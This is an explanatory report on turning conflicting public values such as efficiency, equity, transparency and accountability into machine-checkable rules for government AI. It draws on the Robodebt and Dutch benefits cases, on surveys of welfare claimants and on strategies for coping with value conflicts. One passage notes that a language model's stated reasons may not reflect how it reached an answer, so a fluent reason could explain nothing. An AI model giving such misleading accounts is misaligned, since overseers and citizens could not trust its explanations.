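# Turning conflicting public values into machine-checkable rules for government AI

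## Public values, and what it means to check an AI system against them

Public values are the qualities that people expect government action to have, such as efficiency, equity, transparency and accountability. A benefits office, for example, should pay the right people without wasting tax money, treat similar claims alike, let outsiders inspect how it decides, and answer for its mistakes. Agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, from programs that calculate entitlements to chatbots that answer questions about local law. The public expects the same qualities from these systems as from clerks.

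A value-conformance check is a test, run wholly or partly by machine, of whether an AI system's decision, action or record of decisions meets a rule that stands for a public value. Finding such a rule is difficult because a program cannot test for fairness directly. It can test facts such as whether a refusal letter gives a reason, or whether one district's refusal rate exceeds another's by more than two percentage points. Somebody has to decide beforehand that those facts are an acceptable stand-in for fairness, and what the system may do when more fairness requires more money or time. Scholars of public administration were debating such choices long before this software existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

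### Where the idea comes from

Current interest in the subject has two main sources, which Rutgers (2015), in *As Good as It Gets?*, describes as more or less independent schools. One grew out of a 1995 book by Mark Moore, a Harvard professor writing for public managers, who held that government managers should create public value much as business managers create private value. *Creating Public Value* (Moore, Moore and colleagues, 2020), a teaching note with the same title as the book, explains where the comparison fails. A shop's customers spend their own money and judge what is worth having, whereas taxpayers pay for services that other people often receive, and can express what they want only through an imperfect political process. Moore and his co-authors also count more things as valuable than a shop would: the welfare of individuals, but also that of the community, people's rights and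 duties, and a just social order.

Barry Bozeman and the scholars around him prefer the plural, "public values". De Graaf's book *Value-Based Governance* (December 2025) distinguishes public value, which concerns the outcomes that government should bring about, from public values, the principles and qualities of processes, people and institutions that make those outcomes possible. Checks on AI mostly concern public values. It takes years to learn whether a housing programme has made a city more prosperous, and much besides software affects the answer, but a case file can show today whether a claimant received reasons for a refusal.

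Jørgensen and Bozeman (2007), in *Public Values*, compiled the inventory that later writers cite most often. They collected values from the research literature and sorted them into seven groups, largely by the relationship in which each value matters, such as that between administrators and citizens. In *Framework 1*, Anderson summarises the inventory for students, placing productivity in the inner workings of an organisation and equity in its dealings with citizens. Accountability appears twice, once beside loyalty to political leaders and once beside the honesty and professionalism of employees, so anyone who writes a rule for it must decide who is accountable to whom. Anderson cautions that the inventory mainly reflects European and Anglo-Saxon cultures. Openness, for example, is a high priority in Canada's public sector but not in South Korea's.

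In 1991 Christopher Hood, a British scholar of government, proposed a shorter scheme that sorts administrative values into three families. Frugal and effective administration matches resources to defined tasks, and typically fails through waste. Fair and open administration discharges its duties properly, and fails through bias or abuse of office. Robust and adaptable administration keeps working in bad conditions, and fails by breaking down. Hood measured success in money and time for the first family, trust and entitlements for the second, and security and survival for the third. He conjectured that one organisational design can often serve two of the families at once, but that serving all three equally well is hard.

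None of these schemes gives a programmer a usable definition. De Graaf and van der Wal (2017), in *Without Blinders*, treat public values as qualities and standards that carry weight in public decisions, and they report that most scholars in the field offer no clear definition. Rutgers concludes that the concept is fuzzy and will probably remain so. This vagueness is tolerable in discussion, and even useful, because people who disagree about what equity requires can still talk about it. But a machine needs one meaning, and whoever supplies it settles part of an argument that scholars have left open.

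### Four values in a benefits office

An office's efficiency is the result it gets per unit of money or staff time. If the same staff at a housing benefit office decide 120 claims a day instead of 100, and decide them as well as before, the office has become more efficient.

Equity means that the office treats people in similar circumstances alike and can justify any differences in treatment. Two tenants with the same rent and income should get the same amount whichever district they live in, but a tenant who cannot read the form may need an interpreter when others do not. Writers on AI often narrow equity to non-discrimination between groups, for which they have devised many competing fairness metrics.

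Transparency means that outsiders can inspect the basis for the office's decisions. Publishing the benefit formula and the income limits makes the office more transparent. But a published formula does not explain why a particular tenant's claim failed, so some researchers list the duty to explain a decision to the person affected as a separate value.

Accountability means that an identifiable official or body must answer for a decision and correct it if it was wrong. The letter to the tenant names the office responsible, and a tribunal can make that office defend what it did.

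People often confuse efficiency with effectiveness, which is success in reaching the goal. Moore and colleagues make a related distinction between outputs, the things an organisation does, and outcomes, the changes it exists to bring about. The housing office's outputs include the letters it sends, while the outcome it seeks is that families keep their homes. If the office halved the cost of each letter but no more families kept their homes, a check on cost per letter would still show an improvement.

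De Graaf describes a similar case in Australia, the scheme known as Robodebt. The government set out to recover 1.7 billion Australian dollars in overpaid benefits over five years. It matched benefit records against tax returns, cut back human investigation of the mismatches, and in many cases calculated the debt by averaging a person's earnings over the year. Averaging is cheap, but it makes someone who worked for six months and then lost the job appear to have earned steadily all year, including while on benefits. A federal court ruled the scheme unlawful. The government never made the savings it expected and had to pay back more than a billion dollars to over 400,000 people.

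### When values conflict

A value conflict occurs when serving one public value more means serving another less. De Graaf finds one in every benefits scheme, because the agency should both pay entitled people quickly and prevent wrong payments.

To illustrate the conflict between paying quickly and paying correctly, suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a week and 20 are wrong. If it pays them all immediately, 980 rightful claimants get their money on the first day, and the office must then try to recover 20 wrong payments. If it holds every claim for three weeks of document checks, and the checks catch 15 of the 20 wrong claims, the 980 rightful claimants wait a total of 2,940 weeks, or 196 weeks for each wrong payment stopped.

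The arithmetic alone can't settle whether one stopped payment is worth 196 weeks of waiting, because it supplies no exchange rate between the two. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale can measure them without losing what matters about them. De Graaf quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, for whom incommensurability means that there is "no single currency or scale" for conflicting values. An economist might reply that anything can have a price, and could compare the interest on three weeks' delayed benefit with the sums lost to fraud. That comparison is worth making, but it leaves out the tenant who loses her home because of the delay. It also leaves out the anger of taxpayers who see strangers collect money they had no right to, and de Graaf counts that anger as a real part of the problem.

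Incommensurability does not make the choice arbitrary. Officials can still give reasons for preferring a one-week check to a three-week check, though someone who chose the other way could have good reasons too. Some apparent conflicts are also not real. An office that gains instant access to payroll records may both shorten the wait and catch more errors. The conflict becomes unavoidable once such improvements run out.

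The Netherlands went from lenient to strict benefit checks within a few years. In the early 2010s, de Graaf recounts, the Dutch tax authority paid benefits first and checked later, and a gang exploited the gap by registering people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and claiming on their behalf. After a public outcry, a law took effect in January 2014 that made the whole benefit repayable if a claimant made any mistake, with no exception for hardship. A new computer system wrongly labelled more than 26,000 parents as fraudsters, disproportionately people with an immigrant background, and the resulting childcare benefits scandal brought down the government in 2021. Public-administration scholars class putting one value above all others as a coping strategy for value conflicts, and in this case it was ruinous.

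### The parts of a check

Suppose the housing office uses an AI system to manage its cases, and the system is about to suspend a tenant's payments. A check on it has five parts.

A check can apply to a single action, such as a suspension, or to a sequence of actions, such as a request for documents, a warning letter and then a suspension. Each step in a sequence can be proper on its own while the order or timing is wrong. A check can also apply to a batch of actions, such as every suspension in the past three months.

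To check for fair procedure, a machine needs a rule, for example that no suspension takes effect until 14 days after a warning letter unless an officer has recorded a reason for urgency. Because the rule only stands in for fair procedure, the check can be no better than the rule. In September 2014, a team leader in the Dutch tax authority who was worried about the policy's effect on parents asked for legal advice, and the lawyers answered that everything complied with the law. A machine testing the same cases against the same law would presumably have passed them.

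A check usually returns pass or fail, but a careful design also allows a result of "undetermined". If the date of the warning letter is missing from the file, treating the gap as a pass favours speed, while treating it as a fail favours the tenant. Either way, the check can still flag an action that conforms to the rule (a false alarm) or pass one that does not (a false pass).

Evidence is the check's record of the facts it used, the version of the rule in force, the time and the verdict. Without it, a tribunal cannot reconstruct why the suspension went ahead, and the office has lost some accountability while testing for fairness.

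The last part of a check is the consequence of failing it, without which the office would measure its conduct but not control it. The software may block the suspension or escalate the case, which means handing it to a person. When a batch fails, the office may have to rewrite the rule and reopen old cases.

A runtime check takes place before or during an action and can stop it, while a batch audit examines many past decisions together. The 14-day rule suits a runtime check because one file contains everything needed to apply it and the harm can still be prevented. Equity between groups usually needs a batch audit. If the office suspends 6 per cent of tenants in one district and 12 per cent of similar tenants in another, no single file shows the difference, and every suspension may have passed its runtime check. But the audit takes place after people have lost their money, so an office concerned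 with both kinds of harm needs runtime checks as well.

### Which systems, and why the kind matters

The design of a check also depends on the system being tested. Researchers already have many terms for describing AI, and Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in government*, identified 107 used across various disciplines. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, propose that a technical difference between systems matters when it changes how they affect a public value. Swapping one opaque statistical method for another seldom changes what a citizen can contest, so an official can ignore it, but whether an expert can read the system's logic does matter. The typology has five types of system, which this report reduces to four by combining readable and unreadable scoring models.

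Some systems, such as the benefits-eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California, follow fixed rules that people wrote. Scholars dispute whether such software counts as AI, but the same values are at stake. Its failures have typically come from rules that programmers coded wrongly, so a reviewer can look for them by comparing the code with the statute. The reviewer also needs to check outcomes, because the code alone does not show whether a rule that looks neutral excludes a particular group. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses anyone unemployed for more than six months, which may shut out women who took maternity leave.

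Statistical scoring systems learn their rules from past data. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a case, and an auditor can inspect the weights. Other scoring models are so complex that even experts cannot learn much from reading them. Auditors then have to check them from outside, by feeding in cases and comparing the results. Both kinds of model can carry old inequalities from the data into their scores.

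Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which used outside companies' models to advise business owners, wrongly told users that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city could not inspect how those models had learned. Checking such a system also requires judging prose, which is much harder than comparing a date with a deadline. A language model's account of its reasons may not match how it reached the answer, so a rule that every answer must include a reason could be met by a fluent reason that explains nothing.

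AI agents are systems that take a series of actions, such as reading files and sending notices, with little step-by-step direction. Estonia's Bürokratt, which started as a chatbot with hand-written rules, is an early move in this direction. Its developers are adding a language model that can query the state's databases, and they hope it will one day coordinate the agents of different agencies. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that oversight of agents has to shift from judging outputs afterwards to monitoring and intervening while the system runs. That seems right for harm that a single action can do, since a notice has already gone out by the time anyone reads the log. Batch audits are still useful, because differences in how an agent treats two districts can be detected only over many cases.

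There is still little research on AI agents in government. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. Fifty gave too little detail to establish which kind of system they had studied, and none had studied an agent. Newer papers have had less time to be cited, so this sample may understate how much research on agents exists. Even so, most findings about AI and public values concern older kinds of system. Findings about a scoring tool, where an official can review every output, may not hold for an agent that acts between reviews.

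## Finding the values at stake and where they conflict

Before an office can check an AI system, it has to know which values conflict in the system's work. It needs to list each conflict under the particular decision where the system or its designers must favour one value over another, because a general statement such as "efficiency conflicts with fairness" is too vague. Each entry should also name who gains or loses from the choice and give the source of each value, which may be a statute, a government policy, a professional norm or a public expectation.

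The table below lists sample conflicts for an imagined system that screens benefit applications. The first row is de Graaf's conflict between prompt and accurate payment. In *Managing Value Conflicts in Digital Proactive Public Services*, Hoppe (2024) identified the conflicts over plain language and privacy while studying a planned Dutch application that would tell people about benefits and help them check whether they qualify.

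| Decision point | Values in conflict | People most affected | Source of each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a new claim before or after checking it | Prompt payment and accuracy | Claimants without savings; taxpayers | Benefit statute; fraud policy |
| Choosing which claims to investigate | Effectiveness and equity | Honest claimants in groups that the system flags more often | Fraud policy; equality law |
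| Explaining why the system flagged a claim | Transparency and effectiveness | Flagged claimants; investigators | Legal duty to give reasons; investigators' norm of not revealing their methods |
| Wording a refusal letter | Plain language and legal precision | Claimants who struggle with official prose; tribunals | Public expectation; statute |
| Contacting people who have not claimed | Proactive help and privacy | Entitled people who do not know it; everyone whose records the system searches | Policy on take-up; data-protection law |

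The decision point shows where a check could go, and the source of a value shows who may change how it is balanced against others. An office can rewrite its own letters but needs the legislature to relax a statute. If the law requires the office to give reasons, a rule that gave up that duty to improve fraud detection would be unlawful, however popular it was.

### Inventories and statutes

The quickest way to draft such a list is to start from an inventory of values. Jørgensen and Bozeman's *Public Values* covers government in general, while *Artificial Intelligence and Public Values* reviews the research on government AI and sorts the values it finds into duties, service and social concerns. An inventory makes it harder to forget a value, but it does not show which values conflict in a given office. How often researchers discuss a value is also a poor guide to its importance there. The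 review cites 16 works for transparency but only one for due process, the right to a fair procedure, which a tenant accused of fraud may need more than any other value on the list. Some values, such as sustainability, barely appear. *Mapping AI value alignment practices* (2026), an evidence brief from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), reports that only a couple of expert articles named sustainability as necessary for responsible AI.

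Hoppe's method finds conflicts in an inventory of values by working out which software features each value would require. For example, proactive help requires the application to keep reading people's records for changes in their lives, which conflicts with the privacy requirement that it read as little as possible. Designers can do this before the system exists.

Values drawn from the law have legal authority, and the law often provides exact wording for a rule. But a statute may leave out a value that people turn out to care about a great deal. The Dutch benefits law of 2014 had no hardship clause, so a lawyer listing its values would have found fraud prevention but not mercy for honest mistakes.

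Officials can also apply the wrong law. De Graaf describes how Norway's welfare agency punished people for travelling abroad while on benefits. The agency applied Norwegian rules, although Norway had accepted European Economic Area rules that let people keep sick pay and some unemployment benefits while visiting other member countries. At least 4,100 people lost benefits, and some went to jail. Prosecutors and courts upheld the agency's reading for years, and an official inquiry found that staff had followed political signals and standard practice instead of the law. A list of conflicts should therefore cite the legal provision itself rather than the office's usual manual.

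### The dilemmas of staff

Researchers can also study situations where officials feel torn. De Graaf reasons that a dilemma exists only where two values seem equally important. If one clearly mattered less, the official would follow the other, so a record of dilemmas shows which values matter to officials in practice. Instead of giving staff a ready-made list of values, some researchers ask what good workmanship means in a job such as nursing or guarding prisoners and infer the values from the answers.

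De Graaf compared five Dutch case studies that he and various co-authors conducted between 2011 and 2020. They covered a municipality, a hospital, the police, top public administrators and university teachers, and in each the researchers tried to establish which dilemmas were most common. Across the five, the commonest conflicts were, in descending order:

1. efficiency and effectiveness
2. transparency and effectiveness
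3. lawfulness and effectiveness
4. participation and efficiency

The conflict between efficiency and effectiveness came first in all five settings. It arises whenever the budget runs out before the work is done, and a manager must either cut the service or overspend. Each of the other three conflicts is between a value about how government should act and a value about what it should achieve.

Beyond these four, the conflicts varied with people's work and rank. Of 41 dilemmas among the university teachers, 35 concerned quality against efficiency, quality against equity, or equality against reasonableness. The police stood out for conflicts between lawfulness and transparency, and the hospital for those between efficiency and accountability. Aldermen, the politicians who run Dutch municipalities, perceived many more conflicts than top administrators, and de Graaf observes that the administrators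 work much further from the people their policies affect. One alderman described a road that would help businesses on the edge of a village but cut off its inhabitants.

Conflicts also shift as a policy moves from design to execution. Lawfulness conflicted mainly with effectiveness while officials were forming a policy, and with efficiency once they were carrying it out. In the screening example, the designers might ask whether the law lets them use the bank data that would catch the most fraud. A year later, the lawfulness problem might be the staff time needed to hear every claimant before a suspension. Transparency was easier during early fact-finding, when it can win people's commitment, and officials saw less conflict between transparency and effectiveness during execution and oversight. The sample list is organized by decision point because one entry per pair of values would miss these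 differences.

All five cases are Dutch, and de Graaf calls the results a first impression. *Value conflicts in co-production* (2018), based on three German cases and 24 interviews, found different tensions: inclusiveness against accountability, flexibility against accountability, and productivity against diversity. Accountability appears in two of these but in none of the four most common Dutch conflicts. The difference may come from the type of service rather than the country, since the German cases all concerned services that citizens help to deliver. Even so, an office elsewhere should not simply copy the Dutch ranking.

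An office also should not assume that its value conflicts will stay the same when it adopts a new technology. De Graaf and Meijer (2019) found in *Social media and value conflicts* that social media had brought the Dutch police more conflicts between efficiency and participation, and between transparency and lawfulness. In one case, the police posted a picture of a maltreated dog and asked who owned it. People who thought they knew the owner went after him with baseball bats instead of calling the police.

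The dilemmas that staff report also leave out some conflicts. Officials cope with hard choices partly by making them routine, and then they stop noticing them. Software can also take the choice away from them entirely. Equity does not appear in any of the four most common conflicts, although bias is arguably the most discussed ethical problem of government AI. Equity may be missing because officials handle one case at a time. An office that relied only on its staff might well leave the investigation row out of the sample list.

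### What citizens say in surveys

Schiff, Schiff and Pierson, in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, tested which failures citizens mind. In June 2019 they gave 1,460 American adults a short description of a government algorithm that predicted either a child's risk of abuse or a detainee's risk of missing trial. A control group read only this description. Each of the others also read about one of three failures: the algorithm was biased, even the officials who relied on it could not see how it worked, or it left too little room for a human response. About 180 people read each of the eight versions. All participants then rated their feelings about the algorithm, their trust in its decisions and its effect on the quality of services, each on a scale from −10 to 10.

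Bias lowered these ratings by 1.3 to 1.6 points compared with the control group, or about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread). Lack of transparency lowered them by 0.8 to 1.1 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Lack of human responsiveness had the smallest effects, and of the three ratings only feelings fell by a statistically significant amount. Liberals and conservatives ranked the failures in the same order, and the order was similar in both settings.

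The evidence is fairly strong that people care about both bias and secrecy, but weaker on which they care about more, because the two estimates differ by about half a point and each has a standard error of nearly 0.4. The participants also came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks whose workers tend to be younger and more liberal than the country as a whole.

In two German studies with more than 3,000 participants, people readily gave up transparency. The studies, reported in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022), used conjoint analysis, a market research technique in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once. Each participant made ten choices between two versions of an algorithm, and could also choose to have no algorithm.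 The versions differed in transparency, stakeholders' say in the design, cost per household, and the share of actual burglaries predicted. The second study added an algorithm that predicts skin cancer.

The researchers used the choices to estimate how much utility, or appeal, each feature adds to an option. In the first study, each extra percentage point of burglaries predicted added about 0.15. Giving the police some insight into how the algorithm worked added about 0.68, the same as 4.5 extra points. Suppose a town must choose between an algorithm that gives the police this insight and predicts 5 burglaries in 100, and an opaque one that predicts 10. The five extra points add 0.75, so the opaque algorithm leads by about 0.07. In this kind of model, that means about 52 people in 100 would choose it.

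Across both studies, people gave up transparency for a performance gain of about 4 to 6 percentage points. It made no difference to them whether independent experts tested the algorithm thoroughly or the organisation using it had only a general idea of how it worked. König and colleagues describe the gains as small, which is fair for a skin-cancer test that already finds 85 cases in 100. But predicting 10 burglaries instead of 5 doubles the benefit, so preferring that gain is weak evidence that people place little value on transparency.

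The American and German results can both hold because the researchers measured different things. Schiff and colleagues described a failure with no compensating benefit, while König and colleagues offered better performance in return. Someone can resent an opaque algorithm and still pick it over a transparent one that misses more burglaries. The German participants preferred transparent versions when the other features were equal. But they never had to choose a version described as biased, so the German studies do not show that people would give up fairness for better performance, and fairness was the value whose loss bothered the Americans most. König and colleagues add that people whom an algorithm has harmed may care more about transparency than their participants did.

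The American experiment is a reason to include fairness and transparency in the list of conflicts. The German studies suggest which way the public might lean when an explanation would make fraud detection worse. None of this research establishes the minimum transparency an office needs, though König and colleagues note that having none may not be acceptable in the public sector.

Survey answers also depend on the question. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, people generally put safety ahead of innovation, but the questions were about how to regulate AI, so the result is weak support for a rule about benefit claims. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), American adults chose between pairs of values for AI systems and later saw each pair again in reverse order. On average, they changed their answer for about a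 fifth of the pairs. They also took nine seconds longer on those pairs, which suggests that they were nearly indifferent and not merely careless. When people are almost evenly split between two values, a narrow survey majority may therefore reflect little more than the order of the options.

### When the people affected differ from the majority

A survey of the whole population mostly records the views of people a benefits system will never assess. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared claimants with non-claimants in three studies with 3,249 participants. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), which presented the results to the public, quotes Dong's warning against assuming that the average opinion represents everyone with a stake.

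The first study used a representative sample of 987 Americans, a fifth of them claimants. Participants compared a public servant who took eight weeks to decide a claim with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more claims. They marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average they accepted about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. In the second study, with 1,462 people in the United Kingdom, the figure was 5 points.

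Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale in the United States and 5.7 in the United Kingdom. This gap is hard to see in a simple average. Claimants made up 21 per cent of the Americans who answered for themselves, so the overall American average is 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'.

Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI when asked to answer as a claimant would. They were off by 6.4 points in the American study and by 4.2 in the British one, where the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits improved the guesses. British claimants, by contrast, predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly. An official who has never needed the benefit therefore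 probably can't complete the claimants' side of the list just by imagining their views.

In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, and their choices suggest how claimants and non-claimants differ. Both groups put similar weight on wrongful rejections, but claimants gave speed only about half the weight that non-claimants did. This is surprising, since claimants are the ones waiting for the money. An agency that defended a faster but less accurate system as helping claimants would be relying on a preference for speed that claimants hold less strongly than other people do.

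These gaps are modest on a 100-point scale, and answers varied much more than that within each study, so the two groups' views overlap. A preference for human officials also doesn't show that humans decide better, since the British participants leaned slightly towards a public servant even when the AI was just as fast and accurate. Telling people that they could appeal to a human made no statistically significant difference to their preferences, which gives designers reason to doubt that a right of appeal will make up for a less accurate system.

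An office should record claimants' views separately instead of averaging them with everyone else's, because only claimants are harmed by wrongful rejections, and majority support for a faster system does not mean that claimants consent to that harm. Claimants' views need not always prevail, since taxpayers have a real interest in the system's cost and in preventing fraud.

### Deliberation with those affected

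The Canadian evidence brief, which draws on a systematic review, found that surveys are the most common tool for identifying shared public values. The experts it covers recommend moving towards deliberation, in which people with a stake meet to discuss the trade-offs and hear one another's reasons before settling on a view. However, the brief cites no trial in which deliberation produced a better list of values than a survey.

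The claimant studies nevertheless provide a good argument for it. Survey participants can weigh only what the researchers ask about, in this case speed and accuracy. In the third study, non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both, and Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may give priority to something else that non-claimants fail to recognise. Another questionnaire about speed and accuracy would not reveal what that is, but a claimant at a meeting could say. Similarly, according to SSHRC, Indigenous communities have reported that AI-assisted services lack sensitivity to their norms and values, a complaint that an official working from a standard inventory could easily miss.

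Deliberation also misses some views because the groups are small, people with time and confidence are more likely to attend, and a claimant who depends on the office may hesitate to criticise it. A standing body, such as Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients, can reduce some of these problems. A structured exercise can reach more people, as when the American transplant system asked the public to rank priorities for allocating lungs.

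The methods work best when combined in a particular order. An inventory and the statutes are enough for a first draft, and staff can then say where in the process the conflicts arise. Claimants should see the draft while it is still easy to add a row. A survey is most useful after that, because by then its authors know which trade-offs to ask about and can sample enough claimants. If people still disagree, the list should record who holds which view. Otherwise, whoever writes the rule will settle the matter without knowing that anyone objected.

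## Choosing how to settle each conflict

After an office lists its value conflicts, it needs a way to settle each one. Many economists treat a conflict as a trade-off and look for the best balance between the two values. Some scholars of public administration argue that officials often settle conflicts sensibly without balancing, and have catalogued the methods they use. The disagreement matters for AI because a program can calculate a balance once someone supplies the numbers, while some of the other methods are hard to program and at least one is impossible to program.

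### Conflicts as trade-offs

The American economist Arthur Okun gave the best-known version of the economists' view in a 1975 book on equality and efficiency: "We can't have our cake of market efficiency and share it equally." Brookings' *40 years after Arthur Okun's "Tradeoff," the classic book still has lessons* reproduces the passage.

Okun compared redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket. In his example, described in Reed College's *Arthur Okun and the "Leaky Bucket"* (2016), a case study for economics students, a new tax takes an average of $4,000 from each family in the richest 5 per cent to help the poorest 20 per cent. There are four times as many poor families, so each should receive $1,000, but some of the money is lost to administrative costs and because both groups may work less. If 10 per cent leaks out, each poor family gets $900, and if 99 per cent leaks out, it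 gets $10. Okun asked his readers how large a leak they would accept. Someone who accepts a leak of 50 per cent but refuses one of 75 per cent would take two dollars from the rich to give one to the poor, but would not take four.

Cost-benefit analysis applies the same thinking to government decisions. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which its departments must follow when they propose significant spending, tells analysts to express costs and benefits in pounds where they can and subtract the costs from the benefits. It also tells them to work out "switching values", meaning how far an assumption would have to change before an option stopped being worth the money.

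A switching value helps with the choice between paying quickly and paying correctly. The office in the earlier example could hold 1,000 claims for three weeks, which would stop 15 wrong payments and make rightful claimants wait a total of 2,940 weeks. If each wrong payment would lose £3,000, the checks would save £45,000 before staff costs, or about £15 for each week of waiting. That £15 is the switching value. The office only has to judge whether a week's wait is worse than losing £15, without measuring the harm exactly, and for a family without savings it very probably is.

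This is also the economists' best reply to the claim that such values have no common scale. An office that refuses to put a price on waiting must still either hold the claims or pay them. Holding them implies that avoiding a week's wait is worth less than £15, and paying them implies that it is worth more, so the office would do better to know the figure when it chooses.

Okun thought some things should not be traded. He pointed out that societies forbid people to sell their votes, even when buyer and seller would both be happier, and he thought most people understand "why money shouldn't be able to buy some things". The *Green Book* also requires more than calculation. Analysts must describe the effects they cannot price, consider how gains and losses fall on different groups, and reach a "balanced judgement".

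In practice, officials tend to give the benefit-cost ratio too much weight. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists this continued over-emphasis among the problems to correct, and says the Treasury will make clear that a ratio below one does not automatically mean poor value. Trained officials can at least read the text that accompanies the ratio, but a program that receives only the ratio cannot take that text into account.

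### Conflicts as matters of judgment

In *Managing value conflict in public policy*, Thacher and Rein (2004) draw on crime, retirement and refugee policy to argue that balancing is only one of several ways governments deal with conflicting values. They call it "often difficult and simply unwise" to measure each value in terms of some master value (quoted in Steenhuisen, 2009, *Competing Public Values*). An official may do better to compare the case with earlier ones. They argue that the resulting judgment can be justified even if the official cannot definitively state the reasons for it. They conclude that a choice can be rational without a common scale.

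Philosophers have given this position some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), incommensurable things can sometimes be ranked, and those that cannot are called incomparable. The ancient Greeks could see that a square's diagonal is longer than its side, although they had no number for how much longer. Similarly, an official can judge that a day's delay is better than an eviction without saying how many times better.

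Ranking sometimes fails as well. An official may think that a one-week check is neither better nor worse than a three-week check. If the two were equal, cutting the cost of the three-week check by £1 should make it the better choice, yet the official would probably still be torn. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Other philosophers think that the word "better" is merely vague here. On either view, a program that adds up points has a problem, because it will rank an option scoring 71.3 above one scoring 71.2. Its designers could instead have it treat scores that close as undecided and pass the case to a person.

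The £15 figure looks weaker in light of this argument, because a week's wait can mean a late fee for one claimant and the loss of her home for another. An official who pays the second claimant at once and lets the first one wait is being consistent, even though her two decisions imply different prices for a week. An economist can account for this by setting a separate price for every kind of household, but the list of prices then only records judgments that people have already made on other grounds.

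Judgment has a weakness too, because a claimant can hardly appeal against unstated reasons, and unstated reasons can conceal prejudice. Comparison with earlier cases partly solves this, since a claimant can ask why the office treated someone in the same position differently. Overall, the economists have the better argument for a policy that will apply to thousands of similar claims, because totals matter there and people are bad at judging totals by intuition. Thacher and Rein have the better argument for unusual claims, and an office that automates its work will receive both kinds.

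### Ten coping strategies

Thacher and Rein named three main strategies for coping with a value conflict without a trade-off, and Stewart (2006), in *Value conflict and policy change*, added three more. They aimed to describe what governments do, and the strategies overlap. The table lists these six first. It then lists setting minimums, which Thacher and Rein also mention, and three strategies that other scholars have proposed. The advantages and disadvantages of the first six come from de Graaf's review of the studies with evidence on them. There is less evidence on the other four, and the examples for small steps, minimums and escalation are invented.

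| Strategy | Example | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating the values between offices ("firewalls") | One department protects the environment while others promote production | Each value has a committed defender | Offices learn little from one another, and the conflict returns when they handle similar cases |
| Taking the values in turn ("cycling") | Police departments alternate between crime control and good relations with residents | A clear focus in each period prevents paralysis | Progress on one value may undo progress on the other |
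| Reasoning from similar cases ("casuistry") | Police officers judge how much force a situation calls for | Each case gets its own solution, and staff learn by comparing | It is slow and puts pressure on staff |
| Letting different policies coexist ("hybridization") | Governments add market-style management to an older ethos of public service | Staff may find inventive combinations | Staff get little guidance |
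| Changing by small steps ("incrementalism") | An office checks slightly more claims each year | It softens opposition | Staff who dislike the change may keep their old habits |
| Favouring one value ("bias") | A benefits law puts fraud prevention first | Staff and citizens know what to expect | The neglected values can suffer badly |
| Setting minimums ("floors") | Every claimant gets at least 14 days to answer an accusation | The office need not maximise several values at once | Someone has to defend the level |
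| Escalation | A caseworker refers a clash between fraud rules and hardship to a senior official | Someone with wider authority decides | The decision takes longer |
| Compensation | People living near Schiphol airport got noise insulation when it expanded | Those who lose get something back | It can be expensive to run, or never arrive |
| Deliberately vague policy | Coalition parties agree on a text that leaves the dilemma to an agency | The parties can agree | The agency inherits the problem |

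These scholars studied people and institutions, so the machine versions that follow are an extrapolation from their work to the imagined benefits office.

Favouring one value is the easiest strategy to program. For example, the system might suspend payment whenever a claim's fraud score passes 80, whatever else is in the file. Setting a minimum is nearly as easy, and it protects the value that would otherwise lose. For instance, no suspension may take effect until the claimant has had 14 days to reply. The philosopher James Griffin calls the idea behind this discontinuity. A value outranks its rival up to a certain point, but once there is enough of it, any amount of the rival counts for more. Here, the claimant's time to reply takes priority for the first 14 days, after which any gain in speed matters more than further waiting. A program can test exactly whether the 14 days have passed,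 using only that claimant's file, before any harm occurs.

For small steps, the rule would be a schedule with a stopping condition. For example, the office could lower the fraud threshold by two points every quarter unless claimants win more than 5 per cent of their appeals. Software has no old habits, so the usual drawback of this strategy largely disappears. But the threshold could drift, over twenty small changes, to a level that nobody would have approved in one go.

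Taking values in turn would give each rule a start and end date. People with identical claims would then be treated differently in March than in April. De Graaf suspects that social security often goes through such a cycle, in which an efficient system ignores individual circumstances, causes a scandal, becomes more attentive, and then looks too expensive. A batch audit that covers only one phase would miss the inequality between claimants in different phases.

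An office could separate values by running two programs, one to look for fraud and another to look for hardship. It would still need a rule for when the two disagree, and writing that rule means settling the original conflict. Steenhuisen found a similar problem in research at three infrastructure companies, to which about 150 practitioners contributed. The companies mostly kept values apart instead of balancing them, which left operational staff to make trade-offs that nobody managed. An automated office may have no staff at that stage to handle these conflicts.

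Coexisting policies cause trouble for the same reason. Suppose one policy requires a decision within ten days and another requires a hearing before every refusal. A clerk with 40 hearings outstanding on the ninth day will improvise, but a program needs a rule for which policy gives way. When the office writes that rule, it favours one value or sets a minimum for the other.

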